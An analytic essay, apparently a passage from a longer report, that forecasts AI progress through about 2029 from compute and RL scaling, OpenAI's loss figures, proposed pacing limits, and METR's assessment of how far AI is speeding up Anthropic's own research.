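Todd concluded that the main drivers of AI progress could last until between 2028 and 2032. By then, he argued, either AI will earn enough and contribute enough to research to sustain its own progress, or progress will slow markedly. He gave the two outcomes roughly even odds but said his estimate could move between 30% and 80% from day to day. He also allowed for mixed cases, such as a war over Taiwan that delays everything by several years.

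The slowdown might be milder than Todd suggested. He wrote that if compute and efficiency each grew by 50% a year instead of threefold, a step like the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4 would take over 14 years instead of two and a half. But effective compute, the product of the two, would then grow 2.25-fold a year, and the step would take about seven years. The 14-year figure is right only if effective compute as a whole grows by 50% a year. In either case, a five-year forecast would cover less than one such step instead of two.

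### Reinforcement learning and longer thinking

RL seemed to offer a way around these limits because companies had used so little compute for it. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, used 100,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by one graphics chip) for the RL stage of its R1-Zero model, or 3.75% of the compute it used for pretraining. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) cite this case in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* and add that OpenAI increased RL compute more than tenfold between o1 and o3. A company that starts at 3.75% can easily make one tenfold increase, but a second would bring its RL compute to nearly four times its pretraining compute. The OECD scenarios by Hobbs and colleagues include an estimate that this fast growth would probably slow by 2026, as RL took up most of the available training compute.

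Khatri and colleagues used more than 400,000 GPU-hours to find out what extra RL achieves. They trained models on maths problems with checkable answers and measured the share solved on 1,000 problems held back from training. The results followed an S-shaped curve,

$R(C) = R_0 + \dfrac{A - R_0}{1 + (C_{\text{mid}}/C)^{B}}$.

$R_0$ is the starting pass rate, *A* is the ceiling, $C_{\text{mid}}$ is the compute at which the model has made half of its possible gain, and *B* sets how steeply the curve rises. (*A* and *B* are unrelated to the constants in the pretraining law.) If *B* is 1, ten times the midpoint compute brings 91% of the possible gain, and another tenfold increase raises that only to 99%.

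The ceiling depends on the method. Using more precise arithmetic in the model's last layer raised it from 0.52 to 0.61. Some methods that looked better at first had lower ceilings, so a company that chose a method by its early results could pick the wrong one. With their best recipe, Khatri and colleagues fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of a run and accurately predicted performance over the next 50,000.

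This ceiling applies to one model trained on one set of problems. A larger model in the same study reached a higher ceiling. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024, since updated) notes that the larger model matched the smaller one with a sixth of the RL compute. Better pretraining can therefore make RL useful again after it has stopped helping. A pass rate also can't exceed 100%, so a curve like this isn't evidence that abilities in general will level off.

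*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) finds that most training runs end long before the plateau. Before the plateau, a simpler law fits about as well, in which each tenfold increase in compute adds the same number of points. Predictions from either law were reliable up to about twice the compute in maths and less reliable in coding and planning. That is useful for planning next month's run, but a three-year forecast has to cover increases many times larger.

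Ord argued in 2025 that RL is an expensive way to improve a model. He read OpenAI's charts for o1 as showing that a hundredfold increase in RL compute achieved about as much as a tenfold increase in thinking time. But a company has to pay for longer thinking on every question, whereas it pays for pretraining once. He thinks the rapid progress since 2024 partly reflects a one-off increase in spending, and that progress should slow as RL compute approaches the size of pretraining compute and users refuse to pay for much longer answers.

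Epoch AI's price data partly counter Ord's argument. They showed in 2025 that the price of matching a given benchmark score had fallen between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the task. Even at the slowest rate, the same budget would buy about nine times as much reasoning a year later. Ord's argument is stronger for the hardest new tasks, where nobody has yet had time to cut the price. But it rests on charts for one early reasoning model, and developers have changed their methods considerably since then.

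### OpenAI's figures for prediction error

Pretraining seemed to stall in late 2024, but OpenAI's data suggest that it has recovered. On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published loss figures for the company's base models (models before RL) in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next token, and its logarithm is the loss.

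| Model | Loss on OpenAI's test text |
|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | About 0.99 |
| GPT-4 | About 0.91 |
| The model that began to solve open maths problems | About 0.76 |
| Where Pachocki expects further new abilities | 0.68 to 0.70 |

thezvi, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that the loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. It then fell steeply from GPT-5.3 onwards. OpenAI attributes the drop mostly to long-running research and investment in compute, and only in a smaller part to automation.

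Capability indexes rose throughout the flat stretch, mainly because of RL and longer reasoning, neither of which lowers this loss. If the pretraining gains of 2026 add to the gains from those methods, they help explain why recent progress has been so fast. They also weaken the argument that the trend depends on RL alone and must end when RL gets too expensive.

The test text is a small sample of OpenAI's internal code. Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is a measurement artefact, which thezvi doubts but doesn't rule out. OpenAI also changed how it divides text into tokens after GPT-4, and the chart may not correct for that. Microsoft has since tested its own MAI-2 base model on the same text with the same tokens and got 0.819, about the same as the base model of GPT-5.6 Sol. This shows that two companies can compare scores if one shares its test. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity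 Score to Set AI Safety Limits* reports that Google DeepMind researchers objected that a low score doesn't prove a model is accurate.

The largest unknown is the floor, *E* in the scaling law. If the corrected exponent of 0.178 also applied to OpenAI's models, the effective compute behind each step would depend heavily on where the floor is.

| Assumed floor | From 0.91 to 0.76 | From 0.76 to 0.69 |
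|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 13 times | 6 times |
| 0.65 | 125 times | 290 times |

The next step is easier than the last one if the lower floor is right, but takes more than twice as large an increase if the higher floor is right. A forecaster can't tell from the published numbers which is closer to the truth, and OpenAI acknowledges that it doesn't know the floor. It adds that near the floor, smaller improvements in loss will bring larger leaps in intelligence. That may be true, but it would also let the company interpret slower improvement in loss as continued progress.

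### Whether more of the same will be enough

The inputs could keep growing without producing the systems that forecasters expect. Yann LeCun, whose 2022 prediction about "GPT-5000" failed within a year, still holds that language models are the wrong route to human-level intelligence. His best argument is that text captures little of the world. By his estimate, a four-year-old has taken in far more raw data through the eyes than a language model gets from all its text. He wants systems that learn to predict the consequences of actions, because planning requires predicting outcomes that nobody has written down yet.

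Ilya Sutskever, a leading advocate of scaling, said in a late 2025 interview that AI had moved from a period of scaling back to one of research. He expected a hundred times more compute to make a difference but doubted that it would transform everything. His main reason was that models generalise much worse than people do. A student can become a good programmer with far less practice than a model needs, and can then handle problems unlike the ones they practised on.

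According to *The sample efficiency black hole*, a person hears and reads about 200 million tokens before adulthood, while a frontier model sees at least 50,000 times as many. The essay describes RL as a costly way of making more data, since each skill needs hundreds of experts to write examples and marking schemes, and the model then attempts each task hundreds or thousands of times. If AI improves this way, developers have to pay for each new skill separately, and models will remain unable to do work that no expert can turn into a marked exercise. METR's finding that models still do badly at judgement tasks fits this view.

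Sara Hooker, who led the research lab of the AI company Cohere, doubts that compute predicts performance well. She points to small models that beat much larger ones from a year or two earlier. Llama 3, with 8 billion parameters, outperformed Falcon, with 180 billion, though it was trained with roughly a fifth of the compute. If better methods matter this much, the company that buys the most chips may not make the most progress.

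Believers in scaling can accept nearly all of these facts. Hooker's small models are examples of algorithmic efficiency, and a developer can apply the same improvements to a large model and gain from both the improvements and the scale. Poor sample efficiency matters less for a model than for a student, because the company pays for the training once and can then run millions of copies. Models have also repeatedly learned things from text and RL that critics thought required something else. Pachocki reports that OpenAI's models began to solve open maths problems at a loss of about 0.76, and nobody had written marked exercises for those problems.

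Sutskever's view is also compatible with fast progress, since a period of research could end with a discovery, and companies now have far more compute for testing ideas than they had in the 2010s. The remaining disagreement is about whether models will generalise to work they weren't trained on. Success in mathematics is weak evidence that they will, because a program can check the answers. If a new base model with a lower loss did well at a task such as designing evaluations, without special training for it, that would be better evidence.

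### What a compute slowdown would do to time horizons

Whitfill and colleagues tried to work out how a slowdown in compute would affect METR's trend. In their model, compute lengthens the time horizon in two ways. It allows larger training runs, and it allows more experiments, which lead to better algorithms. Because compute and horizons both grew at steady rates from 2019 to 2025, they derive a simple rule:

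$\text{future horizon growth} = \dfrac{\text{past horizon growth}}{\text{past compute growth}} \times \text{future compute growth}$.

If compute grows half as fast, so does the horizon, with growth measured on a logarithmic scale.

Whitfill and colleagues tested part of this on the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, in which models of different sizes share the same algorithms. A single straight line relating the logarithm of horizon to the logarithm of compute explained about 91% of the variation within families. The horizons levelled off slightly at the top, though less so after correcting for how the developers had divided their budgets. They call this evidence consistent with their theory but not decisive.

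A projection based on OpenAI's own spending forecasts has compute growing at its old rate until about 2028 and more slowly afterwards. In this projection, the 50% horizon reaches one month in 2033 instead of 2029, and the 80% horizon reaches it seven years later than on the simple trend. The delay is longer at 80% because that horizon reaches one month later, so more of its growth happens while compute is growing slowly.

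The dates already look too late, at least for METR's tasks. The reported 50% horizon of about 40 hours is only two doublings short of a working month. Horizons have also been doubling about twice as fast as the old trend, which the model would explain only if compute growth had sped up to match. The world's supply of compute is growing fivefold a year, only slightly faster than training compute used to grow, so something else has probably contributed. The model also assumes that compute, not research labour, limits the discovery of better algorithms. If AI can do much of that research, the rule no longer holds.

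The mechanism is still useful for checking long forecasts. Suppose the horizon doubles every 3.6 months until the end of 2028, and every 7.2 months after that. The three-year forecast from November 2026 then falls from 20 working years to about 8, and the five-year forecast falls from 2,100 to about 80. A slowdown in 2029 therefore matters much more for plans for 2031 than for plans for 2029. Kwa and colleagues expected a smaller effect in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), because they thought companies would partly make up for limits on compute by investing more in algorithms.

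### Deliberate restraint

Companies may also slow down by choice. In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it had "temporarily slowed the pace of scaling", as PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* reports. It had stopped RL training on models intended for release for two weeks while it made its research environments more secure. Its largest planned training run remained on hold until the end of the month, when OpenAI started it.

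A two-week pause hardly affects a multi-year forecast. If horizons double every 3.6 months, two weeks without any progress lowers every later value by about 9%. The real loss is probably smaller, since researchers keep working and chips keep arriving during the pause. A lasting reduction in the growth rate would have a much larger effect, as the slowdown example shows.

Several people who run AI companies say they want something more lasting. Amodei has published two essays titled *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Zvi reports that the second, from around the start of December, sets out five things AI legislation should include and lists steps Anthropic has taken on its own. Pachocki wants developers to agree on a level of loss that none of them will go below until they can monitor their models better. This limit would hold pretraining at a fixed point, however many chips a company had. But it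 wouldn't cover gains from RL or longer thinking, which leave the loss unchanged, so he suggests combining it with other measures.

No such limit exists yet. Pachocki did not propose a first level or a date, and The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026) found no other developer that had agreed to the plan. Microsoft has backed the publication of loss figures, a much smaller commitment. thezvi notes that Anthropic says in the filing for its stock-market listing that the call to pace the frontier "does not describe our own model development or release timelines".

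A company that stops alone also risks being overtaken. *The sample efficiency black hole* cites an Epoch AI estimate that open models are only four months behind the best private ones. If that is right, a six-month pause by one company would delay the world's most capable model only until a rival caught up. Restraint before 2030 is therefore a serious possibility mainly if governments require it or the leading companies make an agreement that outsiders can check.

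## Will AI's share in AI research bend the trend?

A chip shortage or an agreed pause would change the pace of AI progress from outside. AI may also affect its own pace, because developers now use it to write code, run experiments and try out ideas for the next model. "The same trajectory" could therefore mean that capability keeps rising at today's rate, or that the rate itself keeps rising as each model helps to build the next, and these forecasts are very different after three years.

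People usually call this process recursive self-improvement, but the term covers anything from a programmer with a coding assistant to an AI that designs its successor alone. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) examines a narrower idea, "self-sustaining acceleration", in which progress would keep speeding up even if staff and computing power stopped growing. A company could automate all its research without achieving this, if the difficulty of finding new ideas grew faster than the machines' ability to find them. The mathematician I. J. Good didn't allow for this possibility in 1965, when he wrote that machines able to design better machines would "unquestionably" bring an intelligence explosion.

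### The growth equation

Cunningham and colleagues start from a model of innovation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995. Let *A* be algorithmic efficiency, so that if *A* doubles, a developer needs half as much compute to train a model of a given ability. It improves at the rate

$\dfrac{dA}{dt} = R^{\lambda} A^{1-\gamma}$,

where *R* is research effort. The exponent λ is below one if extra researchers partly duplicate one another's work, and γ measures how much harder progress gets as *A* rises. Dividing by *A* gives the growth rate,

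$g = R^{\lambda} A^{-\gamma}$.

If effort stays fixed and γ is positive, growth slows. Economists have found this pattern in industries from farming to semiconductors, where steady progress has required more and more research.

AI changes the equation because better algorithms produce better models, which add to research effort. Suppose that staff and chips stay fixed and that a 1% rise in *A* raises effort by φ%. Then *R* is proportional to $A^{\varphi}$, and

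$g \propto A^{\lambda\varphi - \gamma}$.

Growth speeds up as *A* rises if λφ is greater than γ. Put another way, the loop sustains itself if its strength,

$s = \dfrac{\lambda\varphi}{\gamma}$,

is greater than one.

For example, let λ be 0.5 and γ be 0.4. If φ is 0.4, doubling *A* raises research effort by 32%. That isn't enough to make up for the harder problems, so each doubling takes 15% longer than the last. If φ is 1.2, doubling *A* multiplies effort by 2.3, and each doubling takes 13% less time. The table assumes the first doubling takes six months.

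| Strength of the loop | Gain after three years | Gain after five years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 24-fold | 95-fold |
| 1 | 64-fold | 1,000-fold |
| 1.5 | 1,800-fold | The formula reaches infinity after 46 months |

Something the formula leaves out, such as a shortage of chips for experiments, would have to stop the growth in the last row.

In reality, staff and chips are still growing. If these outside inputs grow at a steady rate $g_X$, growth in *A* settles where the extra effort exactly offsets the extra difficulty:

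$\lambda(g_X + \varphi g) = \gamma g$, and therefore $g = \dfrac{\lambda}{\gamma} \times \dfrac{g_X}{1-s}$.

If the loop's strength, *s*, is below one, AI's help eventually makes progress 1/(1 − *s*) times as fast as it would be without AI, where *s* is zero. At a strength of 0.5, progress doubles in speed and then stays at that speed, so one doubling is not evidence that another will follow. The multiplier rises steeply as *s* approaches one, from five at 0.8 to ten at 0.9.

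The strength of this effect can also change over time. Cunningham and colleagues expect "growth spurts" because AI will help more with some parts of training than with others. Suppose training has two stages that each use 50 units of compute, and AI can improve only one. Making that stage ten times as efficient cuts the total from 100 to 55 units, but another tenfold improvement cuts it only to 50.5. Extrapolating from the first improvement would badly overestimate the gain from the second.

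### METR's study of Anthropic

The best outside evidence comes from METR, whose staff examined Anthropic's internal data from 12 August to 29 October 2026 and published their assessment on 5 November. According to Zvi, the data included scores for unreleased models, training compute, headcounts and records of algorithmic efficiency. METR also interviewed about 15 people.

The main public evidence is a 1.9-fold speed-up (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) in progress since October 2025 on Anthropic's version of the ECI. METR judges overall that Anthropic now improves its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. Growth was already faster during part of that earlier period, which Epoch AI attributes to reasoning models, so this would be a further speed-up.

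METR's estimate relies partly on models that outsiders can't use. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* describes three that Anthropic finished training between July and October. Anthropic had put the speed-up at 1.5 or more in its documentation for Claude Opus 5.5 and at 1.7 in its documentation for Haiku 5.5. Infobae reports that METR's figure is higher than the Haiku 5.5 figure because it includes newer, unreleased models.

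METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. This makes the finding more surprising, because algorithms and other inputs must account for all of it. Suppose that compute had been growing fourfold a year and algorithmic efficiency threefold, so effective compute grew twelvefold. If the index rises linearly with the logarithm of effective compute, doubling its pace requires effective compute to grow 144-fold a year. With compute still growing fourfold, efficiency would have to grow 36-fold instead of threefold. Better training data and better use of RL could account for some of that, but it is still a very large change.

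METR guesses that AI now causes about 80% of the acceleration, but thinks other causes probably played a large part when the acceleration began in late 2025. 80,000 Hours points out that it began around when Claude became able to write code for hours on its own. One Anthropic researcher told METR that colleagues had found promising directions simply by giving Claude ten ideas and seeing which worked.

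Staff also reported being about 12 times as productive with the newest internal model as without AI, double what they reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. METR treated these answers as very weak evidence. They came from informal polls, and even if employees do their own tasks 12 times as fast, the company as a whole doesn't speed up 12-fold. In a survey METR (2026) published in May, respondents thought AI had made their work three times as fast but only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of added value of any group.

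METR saw no sign of a shortage of compute, data or algorithmic ideas that would prevent further progress in the next 12 months. It isn't confident in this assessment because its view of these limits changed several times during the study. The assessment also covers only the first year of a three-year forecast.

In a statement, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the decision to redact most of the key evidence, arguing that details of the speed-up were commercially sensitive and useful to other developers (ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026). That is a reasonable motive, but without the evidence the public has to rely on METR's judgement. METR has some independence because it takes no payment from AI companies, though they give it access to models (KSL, *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research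 group says*).

### Anthropic's own figures

Anthropic also keeps an index of how much of its research AI has automated. In a September post on measuring the pace of AI development, the company put the share of AI research that Claude "leads" at under 1% in February and 26% in August. People still supervise this work, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings.

By Amdahl's law, research would be only 1.35 times as fast if the work Claude leads took no time and AI helped with nothing else. For research to go twice as fast, most of the speedup would have to come from AI helping with work that people still lead. Anthropic's staff likewise told METR that AI speeds up research mainly by assisting people.

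Zvi quotes Benjamin Todd's extrapolation of the index, in which Claude leads Anthropic's research by mid-2027 and the research is plausibly close to fully automated by the end of that year. Two measurements can't support such precise dates. A straight line from 1% to 26% passes 50% in February 2027 and 90% near the end of that year, but a logistic curve through the same points passes 50% in October 2026 and 90% in February 2027. The last tasks may also be harder to automate, which would flatten either curve.

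The amount of code gives another estimate. Anthropic's engineers merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024, but Anthropic thinks this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Kwa (2026) nevertheless argues that if the new code is as good and as concise as the old, every standard economic model implies that coding agents more than double a researcher's output. For example, if code and other work contribute equally, and output is proportional to the square root of each, eight times the code gives 2.8 times the output. Some of Kwa's colleagues at METR disagree with his assumptions. The most doubtful is that the new code is as good and as concise, because agents can produce long programs with very little effort.

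Anthropic's public statements were more cautious until recently. In its August risk report, the company said AI had made its research much faster but had not yet doubled its speed. Benzinga (2026) reports that Anthropic had also become less confident in this assessment because its most concrete tests were saturating. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version of the report gave a central estimate of just under two times, and that Anthropic thought it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators.

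The difference between 1.97 and 2 is far smaller than the uncertainty in either figure, but 2 is Anthropic's threshold for stronger precautions. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the July models posed little catastrophic risk but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. In May, METR (2026) had criticised Anthropic's February risk report for overlooking the possibility that AI could substantially speed up research before fully automating it.

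McCandlish promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis in the weeks after METR's study, including its position relative to its thresholds. 80,000 Hours reports that Anthropic has since declared in its stock-market filing that it has crossed the threshold of two years' progress in one year. The company based this on its current pace and what it expects from its next models.

### Other explanations for the faster scores

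Toby Ord argues that the scores fit a smaller speedup. Claude Mythos came from a much larger training run, and larger runs usually bring a one-off jump. Allowing for that, Ord finds progress only 1.4 times as fast as before. Anthropic's index used to gain 15 points a year, and it gained 29 in the last year. A rate 1.4 times the old one accounts for 21 of those points, and a single jump would account for the other 8.

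If AI caused 80% of this smaller speed-up, its contribution would be a factor of about 1.3, at the top of the range that Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected for 2026. However, the earlier record presumably also contains jumps from larger training runs, so removing one from only the recent data would make the new trend look too slow. Buck Shlegeris, also of Redwood Research, separately objects that METR based its judgement mainly on the redacted evidence. He may be right, but that gives readers who can't see the evidence little reason to prefer METR's figure to Ord's.

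Extra spending could also explain part of the change. Training compute is only one thing a company buys, and Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that final training runs used 10% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024. Most of the rest went on experiments. A company that spends much more on experiments, staff or expert-written training tasks can speed up without help from AI. METR lists non-AI causes among the reasons its estimate might be too high. According to 80,000 Hours, hiring, new data or a research breakthrough may have started the acceleration but can't explain why it has lasted. The public report doesn't contain enough data to test this claim.

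Anthropic may also have been catching up with its rivals. Its speed-up looks smaller when METR compares its models with other companies' models rather than its own earlier ones. OpenAI's internal index has risen only slightly faster than Epoch's index of public models. If Anthropic was adopting methods that others already had, its faster growth should fade once it catches up. But 80,000 Hours says Anthropic's three unreleased models are better than anything the public has seen, so Anthropic is no longer catching up with public models, though it could still be behind other companies' private ones.

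The scores may exaggerate the change, because Anthropic's index measures tasks that are easy to check. Todd thinks it probably contains more coding and agent tasks than Epoch's index, which depends more on mathematics at the high end. METR is unsure how far the acceleration extends to broader, less clearly specified work. METR also says the index might understate progress, because mathematics scores have hardly accelerated even though models have begun to solve famous open problems.

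Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the "narrow" abilities that improve algorithms, such as making a training program run faster, from the "broad" abilities that most employers need. The loop needs only the narrow abilities, and the broad ones could improve much more slowly. AI research could therefore speed up dramatically while agents remain poor at judgement tasks, at least until a lack of judgement holds back the research too.

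### Is the loop strong enough to sustain itself?

In September, before METR's study came out, Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimated the loop's strength. They calculated that it would sustain itself if each additional ECI point made AI research at least 15% more productive. From reports of how much AI helps engineers, they estimated that each point had raised productivity by about 9% since the launch of coding agents. They concluded that the loop was not yet self-sustaining but was getting stronger.

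A simple calculation gives a threshold close to theirs. If companies triple their research effort each year, and better algorithms supply half of the index's 14-point annual gain, then a threefold increase in effort yields seven points, so each point requires about 17% more effort. If each point also improves AI enough to add 17% to research effort, that increase is enough to produce the next point, and the loop can continue without more staff or chips.

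By these estimates, the loop's strength is about 0.6 (9% divided by 15%), which would eventually make algorithmic progress 2.5 times as fast as without AI's help. If algorithms used to supply half of the index's growth, and the other half continues at the same rate, the index would rise 1.75 times as fast. METR's finding is therefore compatible with a loop that isn't self-sustaining, although the formula doesn't show how soon progress would reach that pace.

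This estimate is fragile because the 9% depends on reports of how much AI helps. METR's survey suggests that people report much larger gains when asked about speed than about value. The feedback loop could also strengthen quickly if AI learns to do more of the research itself, or weaken if experiments start to use all the available chips. Revenue from better models adds another loop, because it pays for more chips, but building data centres and factories takes longer than improving software.

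### What this does to a three-year projection

The table applies these possibilities to Epoch's index, starting from GPT-6 Astra's 167 points in September 2026 and an earlier rate of 14 points a year.

| Assumption | Gain by September 2029 | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier rate continues (Anthropic was catching up, or the speed-up doesn't extend to this index) | 42 points | 209 |
| Twice the rate for one year, then the earlier rate | 56 points | 223 |
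| 1.4 times the rate throughout (Ord's figure) | 59 points | 226 |
| Twice the rate for two years, then the earlier rate | 70 points | 237 |
| Twice the rate throughout (METR's judgement, applied to the whole frontier) | 84 points | 251 |
| Two, three and then four times the rate | 126 points | 293 |

The earlier rate would produce one more improvement as large as the one from GPT-4 to Astra, and the doubled rate would produce two. If every five points doubles the 80% time horizon, the 16-minute horizon of OpenAI's agents on real research tasks would grow to about two working weeks at the earlier rate and about 15 working years at the doubled rate. This rule is unreliable for real work, and nobody has tested it over so large a range, but the example shows how much depends on the rate.

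Sustaining twice the rate throughout also requires chips and spending to keep growing. A feedback loop with a strength below one multiplies the growth from these inputs but can't replace it, so if their growth halves, the speed of AI progress will eventually halve too. The final row needs a loop that keeps getting stronger. 80,000 Hours describes an even steeper path, in which two years of progress take six months, then three months, then six weeks. METR found no bottleneck that would clearly prevent this in the next year, but a single doubling doesn't make it likely.

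Public scores should soon help separate the slower cases from the faster ones. By September 2027, the best model would score 14 points higher at the doubled rate than at the earlier rate, nearly the difference between GPT-5 and Astra. One unusually large training run could produce more than half of those 14 points, so forecasters should wait for several models from more than one company before adopting the faster rate.
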